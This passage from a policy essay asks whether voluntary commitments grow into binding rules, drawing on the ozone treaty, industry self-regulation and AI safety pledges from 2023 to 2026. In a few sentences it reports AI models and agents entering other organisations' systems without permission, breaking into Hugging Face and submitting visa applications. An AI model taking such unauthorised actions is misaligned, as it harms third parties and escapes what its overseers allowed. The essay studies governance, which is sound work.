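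| 1992, Copenhagen | An earlier phase-out, by 1996 in industrialised countries, and the first limits on some substitutes |
| 1997 and 1999, Montreal and Beijing | Tighter limits on a pesticide, trade licences, and controls on producing substitutes |
| 2016, Kigali | Large cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The treaty's design made each further step easier. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, which gives governments a regular occasion to ask for more. To tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, governments can make an "adjustment", which binds every member once a large enough majority adopts it, without parliaments having to ratify it. Only adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. The treaty also bars members from trading in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so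 staying out meant losing customers and suppliers.

Every country eventually joined the treaty, and compliance has been good but imperfect. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had begun to rise again, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists who review the treaty expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

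It is less clear how much the first steps caused the later ones. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties tend to attract wide membership when they require little more than countries would do anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler supported this reading in *The Voluntary Provision of a Public Good* (1997), where they found that many countries had cut CFC emissions substantially before the Montreal Protocol took effect. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, so a rich country could gain from acting even if others did not. The chemical companies also found substitutes, and a worldwide ban on the old products then created a market for the new ones.

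This objection is stronger for the first Montreal cuts than for what came later. The fund and the trade restrictions gave developing countries new reasons to join, and no government could have created either alone. The Vienna Convention's own contribution was probably modest. It gave governments a place to negotiate when the Antarctic findings arrived, which may have saved a year or two.

The 1992 UN climate convention also started with general duties, reporting and regular meetings, but it did much worse than the ozone treaty. Governments added binding emissions cuts for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. So a small first agreement and regular meetings are not enough to secure larger obligations. Replacing fossil fuels was also a bigger task, since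 it meant changing most of the world economy, whereas a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs.

### Budgets, contracts and two American frameworks

Two voluntary frameworks from Barack Obama's presidency show that whether a pledge becomes an obligation depends heavily on who has the power to make it compulsory. In 2013, Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to produce guidance on protecting power grids, banks and other critical systems from cyberattack. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and companies were free to ignore it. It gave organisations a common vocabulary and five functions for organising their security: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

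Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how the framework became compulsory for the government itself. Every federal agency already had an official responsible for information security and an inspector general who audited that security each year. In 2016, officials reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five functions, so agencies began using its terms in their answers before anyone required them to adopt it. In 2017, Donald Trump ordered agencies to adopt the framework, and the White House budget office gave them 90 days to report how they were adopting it. An agency with a poor plan risked cuts to its technology budget.

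Government purchasing then spread the framework further. A company that wants a federal contract has to satisfy the agency it sells to, so standards for agencies tend to become standards for their suppliers. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, also gave companies that follow a recognised framework a legal defence in data breach lawsuits. Neither measure forces a company to use the framework if it does not want government business or legal protection, and it is still voluntary for most private owners of critical systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2020 that most of the responsible agencies could not tell how widely companies were using it.

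The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had no set route from small pledges to larger obligations. The White House published it in February 2012 as seven principles, such as giving people control over what companies collect about them. Companies were to turn the principles into voluntary codes, and Obama promised to work with Congress to make the principles law. On the same day, online advertising groups agreed to honour a browser setting called Do Not Track. Negotiators never settled what honouring it would involve, and most websites went on ignoring it. In 2015, privacy groups walked out of government-run talks on a code for facial recognition because the companies would not accept even a basic requirement to ask for consent.

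The administration also drafted a bill in 2015 that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the principles. Industry thought it would hold back innovation, while privacy groups objected that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it. California passed its own privacy law in 2018 and many states followed, so the binding rules came from states rather than Congress.

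Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The president could give orders to agencies and influence their budgets, but the government was not a significant customer of Facebook. This explanation is convincing but partial. It also means that the cybersecurity case is a poor example of one agreement leading to another, because the first request went mainly to private companies and the later obligation fell on government agencies. The voluntary stage tested and popularised a standard, but it did not make those who had agreed to it more willing to accept a duty.

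For AI, Liu suggests using federal contracts to strengthen the voluntary review of new models that Trump established in June 2026. Developers want those contracts, but a developer that finds the conditions too demanding can give up the sale. An agency can also set conditions more easily for a model it buys than for one that a developer uses only internally. Liu notes that a later president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

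### Responsible Care

After a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical companies faced demands for much stricter regulation. The Canadian industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association required every member to take part and commit to codes covering pollution, worker safety, transport and emergency planning. It did not expel companies that failed to follow the codes, and in the early years no outsider checked whether they did.

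In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used public records of toxic releases to compare programme members' factories with those of other American chemical companies, adjusting for size and type of production. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to take part. Members' pollution fell, but no faster than other companies', and by some measures more slowly. A member that compared only its own emissions before and after joining might have credited the programme with the improvement.

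King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A company could enjoy the programme's reputation without paying for improvements, and companies that did pay had to share the credit with those that had not. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that taking part had raised factories' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, after allowing for existing differences between participants and other companies.

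*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that Responsible Care had made accidents at participating factories much less likely. This makes sense if companies act where their own interests are strongest. An explosion can destroy a factory and bankrupt its owner, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people. Voluntary AI safety programmes might likewise do more to reduce failures that embarrass the developer than to reduce risks it can pass on to everyone else.

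The trade association later made Responsible Care stricter by requiring members to be certified by outside auditors, partly because critics had shown how little the programme had achieved. It is uncertain whether the programme also held off legislation. Congress left the main federal law on chemical safety largely unchanged from 1976 until 2016, but this inaction began long before Responsible Care, and companies lobbied against changes throughout.

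### Asking food companies twice

Animal welfare campaigns come closest to a test of repeated requests, because the same groups went back to many of the same companies. The groups first asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A campaign usually began with private talks, and if those failed, the group organised protests and bad publicity until the company agreed or the group gave up. In the United States, McDonald's agreed in September 2015, and nearly every big restaurant chain and supermarket had done the same within about a year.

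The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign for cage-free pledges, reported in 2024 that companies around the world had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. McDonald's finished switching to cage-free eggs in the US about two years early. But the 89% figure overstates progress for the hens, because it counts a small café chain the same as a supermarket and excludes pledges that were not yet due. Many of the largest American pledges had a 2025 deadline. The US Department of Agriculture had estimated that meeting all of them would require about 70% of the country's laying hens to be cage-free, and in 2025 the share was a little over 40%. Kroger, a major supermarket company, had already replaced its target of 100% by 2025 with about 70% by 2030.

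Laws also explain part of the increase. California, Massachusetts and several other states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies had to keep their pledges. The pledges may have helped those laws pass by creating a supply of cage-free eggs and a group of companies that did not mind a ban. But California voters had already restricted cages in 2008, before the main wave of pledges.

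Around 2016, campaigners turned to broilers, the chickens raised for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to buy birds that have more space, better light and things to perch on or peck at. It requires slaughterhouses to stun the birds with gas instead of shackling them while they are conscious. It also requires slower-growing breeds, because fast-growing birds often suffer from lameness and heart problems. More than 200 companies signed in the United States, and hundreds more signed in Europe. The deadline was 2024 in the United States and 2026 in Europe.

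Getting companies to sign went well, but very few American companies had switched breeds by the deadline. KFC's British and Irish business, which had signed in 2019, announced in 2024 that it would not meet the breed requirement by 2026, and several other British restaurant chains have since left the commitment. McDonald's never signed. In 2017 it published its own, weaker chicken policy, which did not include a change of breed. It kept to that policy through a long campaign by several groups, even while it was ahead of schedule on its egg pledge.

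This is weaker evidence than it first appears for the stock account, on which companies that had given campaigners one thing would be less willing to give another. Most of the big British supermarkets declined the full commitment but gave their chickens more space anyway. Across the industry, progress has been weakest on breed, which is the most expensive part. If the earlier campaigns had used up the companies' goodwill, they should have resisted the cheap parts of the second request as well.

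Cost explains the pattern better. A restaurant chain can switch to cage-free eggs in a few months and pay moderately more for one of its many ingredients. A chicken restaurant that makes a broiler commitment pays more for its main ingredient. The consultancy ADAS estimated in 2024 that the full European commitment would raise the cost of producing chicken meat by 37.5% per kilogram. Poultry producers paid for that study, so the figure may be high, but slower-growing birds do need more feed and time.

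Campaigners say a company decides by comparing what it would lose by giving in with what it would lose by holding out. They admit that both are hard to estimate, and that a company also has to consider whether agreeing will mark it as an easy target. If they are right, a company that gave in to demands about eggs could refuse demands about broiler chickens without having changed its opinion of the campaigners.

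Companies may have been more likely to withdraw later because they signed before they knew what their promise would cost. Campaigners did not know at first which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever ones a certifier, Global Animal Partnership, would approve after research at the University of Guelph in Canada. This was a clever way to get a specific promise before the science was ready. AI developers who promise to pass a future safety test also commit before they know the cost, and some will reconsider when they see the test.

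### What the cases that escalated had in common

Ozone protection, European car emissions and automatic braking all moved from a modest commitment to a much larger binding one. In each case, someone regularly published figures that outsiders could compare with what companies or governments had promised. These figures helped whether or not the first promise succeeded. NHTSA could cite widespread braking systems as proof that the technology worked, and the Commission could cite missed targets as proof that promises were not enough. Early Responsible Care had no comparable check on whether companies followed its codes, so critics had to assemble the evidence themselves years later. Publishing figures is not sufficient, since campaigners tracked the broiler pledges closely and companies still broke them.

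Where pledges grew into obligations, someone also had the power to impose the next step on reluctant parties. The EU could fine carmakers, Congress could order NHTSA to write a rule, and members of the ozone treaty could cut off trade with countries that stayed out. The cybersecurity framework became compulsory only where the White House had the power to require it. The privacy principles depended on Congress, which did not want them, and animal welfare groups could only threaten bad publicity. An advocate who asks for a voluntary commitment should therefore know who could make it binding, and preferably have started talking to them.

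The larger obligation also has to be affordable by the time it applies. CFC makers had substitutes, and most carmakers already sold cars that could brake automatically. The parts of the braking rule now facing delay are the hardest for current cars to meet, and the broiler commitment broke down over its most expensive requirement. A first pledge can give companies time to bring the cost down, as the braking pledge probably did, but it does little about costs that don't fall with experience, such as feeding a chicken for longer.

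A disaster or an alarming discovery speeds up the move to larger obligations but does not seem to be necessary. The Antarctic findings transformed the ozone negotiations, while no comparable shock preceded the braking rule. Bhopal was one of the worst industrial accidents in history, yet the American chemical industry's main response was a programme that did not reduce pollution.

Friendly relations are not among these conditions. The carmakers who kept their braking pledge sued over the rule that followed it, and the European carmakers who had missed their own pledge made faster progress when a law became likely. Goodwill may have mattered in private meetings that left no record, but these outcomes can all be explained without it.

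Requests to AI developers differ in the same ways. Publishing a safety framework or paying for an outside audit has a limited cost, like buying cage-free eggs, while the cost of a pause has no obvious upper limit. A developer's fear of falling behind could give campaigners unusual leverage, since even a short disruption or a damaged reputation hurts a company more in a close race. But that leverage would have to be very large to make a company accept a long pause while its rivals continued, so the larger request probably has to go to governments.

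## What became of AI safety pledges between 2023 and 2026?

Two American presidents, several foreign governments and three state legislatures have asked AI developers for safety commitments since 2023. Most of these requests went to the same few companies.

| Date | Measure | Who asked | Who agreed or supported it | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Biden administration | Seven companies, eight more in September, Apple a year later | First major promises by leading developers to a government |
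| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Britain and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 | Published frameworks, and a promise to stop if risks passed set thresholds |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | European Commission | Most leading developers, but not Meta | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | California | Anthropic | Penalties for breaking one's own framework |
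| December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | A state office to oversee developers |
| 2026 | SB 315 | Illinois | OpenAI and Anthropic | Annual outside audits from 2028 |
| June 2026 | Order on model review | Trump administration | Voluntary for each developer | Up to 30 days' government access before wider release |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Trump administration | Six companies | Outside auditors and board committees at every signatory |

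### The 2023 promises and how companies kept them

The companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments promised to search their models for dangerous flaws and let outsiders do the same, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

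The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers to report the safety tests of their largest models to the government, which made a small part of the pledge binding. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the pledge, so it formally remained in place.

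*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. The team turned phrases from the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

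| Signed | Score of each company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all 16 was 53%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 37%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

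Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The researchers gave companies no credit where they had published nothing, which probably makes the security scores too low. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing evidence, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three security indicators. Other scores are too generous. Companies whose models produce no sound or images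 got full marks for labelling them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The companies that signed first scored higher, but that doesn't mean signing early made them try harder. Apart from Inflection, the July 2023 group consists of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they are mostly the largest developers. Inflection signed on the same day but scored below the September average, though Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in early 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business fitted the commitments better.

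The scores also cannot show what difference the pledge made, because nobody scored the companies before they signed it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publicly report, after six months, what they had done for each commitment, partly so that outsiders could tell new behaviour from old. They also wanted more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does. Several of the 2023 signatories had promised to protect the weights of advanced models even though they developed few or no models.

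### Seoul and Brussels

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments won promises from companies well beyond the American industry, including Zhipu AI in China, Mistral in France, and Samsung. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

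METR's 2025 comparison covered the policies of a dozen companies, which suggests that several of the 20 signatories had missed a deadline that anyone could check. The governments that organised the pledge could not penalise them, but had still moved the leading developers from general promises about testing to written policies.

The European Union passed its law first. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and independent experts then wrote a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with it. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they meet their duties under the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, benefits much like the credit for early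 action that Lyon thought would build support for environmental laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticized other parts, especially those on copyright. Meta and xAI both objected to the code's contents, not to how often governments had approached them.

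### Three state laws

SB 53 turned the frameworks from Seoul into a legal duty in California. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safeguards, obliges them to disclose evidence about them, and gives public bodies some power to check. If the evidence shows that the safeguards are poor, legislators can use it to justify stricter rules. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so some of those involved now work for companies the law covers.)

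According to Ziosi, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but that requirement was removed before the bill became law. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes with the legislature, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul presented the result as building on California's framework. The final law still goes further than California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report most serious safety incidents, where SB 53 allows 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

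Illinois enacted an audit requirement that California and New York had both dropped. Under SB 315, developers will need an outside audit every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although it would bind them. About two years earlier, in 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits. But SB 1047 would have imposed many other requirements, so audits may not have been OpenAI's main objection.

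### Washington's voluntary route

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, its AI testing body signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration kept the body, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026.

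By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. A company would be unlikely to do that for testers it distrusted. The first two companies also kept cooperating through a change of president, and three more joined them, which is some of the better evidence for the view that requests build goodwill. But the companies may also cooperate because the agreements give them expert testing and better relations with a government that buys AI.

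The next request met more resistance. Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models, which he had planned to sign on 21 May, because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

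Developers are free to ignore the order, which creates no licence or permit. Yet the industry bargained over the length of the voluntary request, which suggests that such requests constrain companies more than critics of pledges often assume. Companies presumably expected that refusing the president would be awkward once the system existed. Outsiders have had trouble judging the system. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

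Under the accord of 29 September, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole system. The auditor reports its findings to that committee, and nothing in these four layers requires the company to publish them. Mascellino notes that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

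Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and that "this is a start", as Duball reported. Someone who thinks requests build goodwill would hope to hear this from a company that had just made a commitment. But it was easy to say, and Meta had signed promises in 2023 and 2024 that others described as first steps, then refused to sign the EU code.

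Trump's officials did follow up, through a task force he had appointed called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches and hacks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

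On 3 December, the task force met the signatories and announced deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about board committees is looser. The companies "will aim" to convene them by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

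Companies still face no penalty for missing a date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline without a completed audit. The dates are nonetheless an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, which is a much clearer question than whether it has "empowered" its safety team.

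### Who kept saying yes

All seven developers in the next table signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI signed the White House ones in 2023.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | EU code, 2025 | Federal testing agreement by May 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed | Since 2024 | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed | Since 2024 | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Signed | 2026 | Signed |
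| Microsoft | 73% | Signed | 2026 | Did not sign |
| Amazon | 67% | Signed | None announced | Did not sign |
| Meta | 67% | Refused | None announced | Signed |
| xAI | Had not signed | Safety chapter only | 2026 | Signed |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to every pledge. If each request used up goodwill, the companies that had agreed most often should have been the first to stop. Meta turned down the EU code but signed the accord 14 months later, so its refusal didn't end its cooperation. Microsoft and Amazon are the best evidence that requests use up goodwill, because they signed the earlier pledges but not the latest. They may not have refused, though, since the White House presumably decided whom to invite.

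The three companies that did best on the 2023 commitments were also the three that agreed to everything later. Keeping a promise may have made the next one easier, as the growth account predicts. Or these companies may have had more staff and more interest in safety rules all along, which would explain both the scores and the signatures. Seven companies are far too few to tell which explanation is right.

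### The evidence for forestalling

On the day six companies signed the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to models before release. The coincidence fits the view that pledges hold off laws. Basu said the accord formalised industry self-regulation as Washington's response to the summer's safety failures, and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

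However, the accord probably did not cause the bill's defeat, because Trump had opposed new AI rules long before any company signed it. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he had already refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In September, he cited the models' complexity as a reason to doubt that outsiders could police them. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave different reasons for the lack of legislation, saying that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

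Neither man said a law was unnecessary because companies had promised enough. They may not have given their real reasons, since a politician who wants to vote against a bill can use an accord to justify it. But the accord seems to have resulted from opposition to legislation rather than caused it. The case that it forestalled legislation would be stronger if senators who had backed mandatory access had changed their minds once the companies signed.

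New York's experience doesn't clearly support the idea that pledges forestall regulation either. The RAISE Act lost its audit duty after heavy industry opposition, and companies whose pledges had satisfied legislators would not have needed to lobby so hard. California's SB 53 does seem to have helped forestall stricter rules in New York. It required no audits, and companies could cite it as a moderate model when they asked for consistency. A pledge written into law can thus limit what the next state requires, though the limit was not very firm, since Illinois then went beyond it.

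Anthropic's draft bill raises a different worry, that a company might offer Congress a mild law to head off a stricter one. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential text in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), model evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have stopped a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

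Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the wording was the only problem, the new version should either keep laws like Illinois's audit requirement or replace them with rules at least as strict. Even the leaked draft would have created binding federal rules where almost none exist. Whether it would have been an improvement depends on which state laws it would have removed and whether Congress would otherwise have passed something better.

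For supporters of pledges, the most troubling evidence is how little the federal position has moved. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations replaced them, yet the 2026 accord, more than three years later, mentions a law only as an eventual possibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the only way to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

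California, New York and Illinois passed their laws even though the same companies had already made the same pledges, so pledges alone were not enough to stop legislation. Those states differed from Washington mainly in who held power and what they wanted, which explains the federal deadlock better than the pledges do.

### Federal bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had not passed a general safety law for frontier AI. The most sweeping proposal before it was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. According to *Reason* magazine, Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

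The more moderate proposals have not passed either, including Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill and the mandatory audits the ARI coalition requested in September. Anthropic was still revising its own draft.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Democratic control makes a hearing more likely, but Trump will remain president, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Some of the accord's deadlines fall before the new Congress begins and others fall after. If the audits go ahead, the new Congress will be able to ask what they cost and what they found before deciding whether to require them.

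### Why companies came to accept more

Developers agreed to more in 2026 than in 2023, at least on paper. Some advocates would say this is because requests build goodwill, so each agreement made the next one easier. Several other things also changed over those three years, and their timing helps show which mattered.

The security incidents of 2026 clearly influenced the accord. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord includes a promise that models will not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which had no close equivalent in the 2023 commitments. The task force's demand for prompt reports also followed a particular event. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) traces the task force's first action to an Anthropic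 test model that had submitted visa applications.

Incidents also make it riskier for companies to refuse requests for safety commitments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawyers filed a class action in San Francisco, arguing that the company had broken a computer fraud law. They cited SB 53 to support their claim that the agents' autonomy was no defence. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that might face such claims gains something if it can show a judge that an outside auditor has checked its controls.

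California and New York acted in 2025, and Trump signed the review order more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents can't explain those measures. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* names more capable models as the catalyst for the order. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on a large scale without human help. Until then, the administration had resisted almost anything that might slow AI down. It changed course because of what the models could do, and there is no sign that advocates had built up goodwill with the White House.

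Public opinion can't by itself explain why companies gave way in 2026, because most Americans already favoured safety rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Politicians may have come to think voters cared more about the issue after a summer of incidents and with an election in November. That would have made the accord attractive to Trump as well as to the companies, since it let him show concern without signing a law.

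The wish for a single national standard explains some of the companies' choices. A developer that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and OpenAI had already asked for federal rules during the fight over SB 1047. This motive also fits the warm response to the RAISE Act once it resembled SB 53, and the clause on state laws in Anthropic's draft. It fits less well with both companies' support for an audit duty in Illinois, which made the rules less uniform because neither California nor New York had imposed one. They may have hoped that Illinois would become the model for a federal law, but opposing the duty would have been a simpler way to keep the rules alike.

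The remaining explanation is CSIS's finding that the new state laws mostly require what leading developers already do. However, SB 53 also covers protecting model weights, the promise with the lowest compliance score, which legislators should have left out if they copied only what was easy. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The law sets no standard for that protection, but developers can no longer say nothing about it, as 11 of the 16 signatories had.

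The same explanation works for Illinois, allowing for timing. The state's audits begin in 2028, more than a year after the accord's signatories are due to have hired auditors. Signatories that keep that promise will face a smaller new burden when the legal duty starts. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that supported the bill, had also dealt with government testers since 2024, longer than any other developer. They may have learned from this that giving outsiders access was bearable, as Rittle's account of helping would predict. But they also had the best scores on the 2023 commitments, so they may have been the most willing from the start.

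More capable models and the incidents they caused best explain the federal measures of 2026. The best explanation for the companies' response to the state laws is that the burden was manageable. Earlier pledges probably helped by making some of those burdens manageable. This is a narrower gain than increased goodwill, because pledges could have this effect even if the companies had come to dislike the people asking for them.

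### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and not to pass a limit without first showing adequate safeguards. The limits would rise over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

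This goes well beyond the accord, which doesn't limit what a company may build. It also avoids the problem Anthropic had seen in pausing alone, because it depends on agreement among developers. But like OpenAI's earlier call for shared standards, it doesn't require the company to do anything until the others accept.

Much would depend on how developers measured ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model has lower perplexity when it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that every developer can calculate, like the grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in the European carmakers' pledge.

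Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on the same measure, perplexity, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, because that can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. European carmakers had got round their target in a similar way by selling more diesels.
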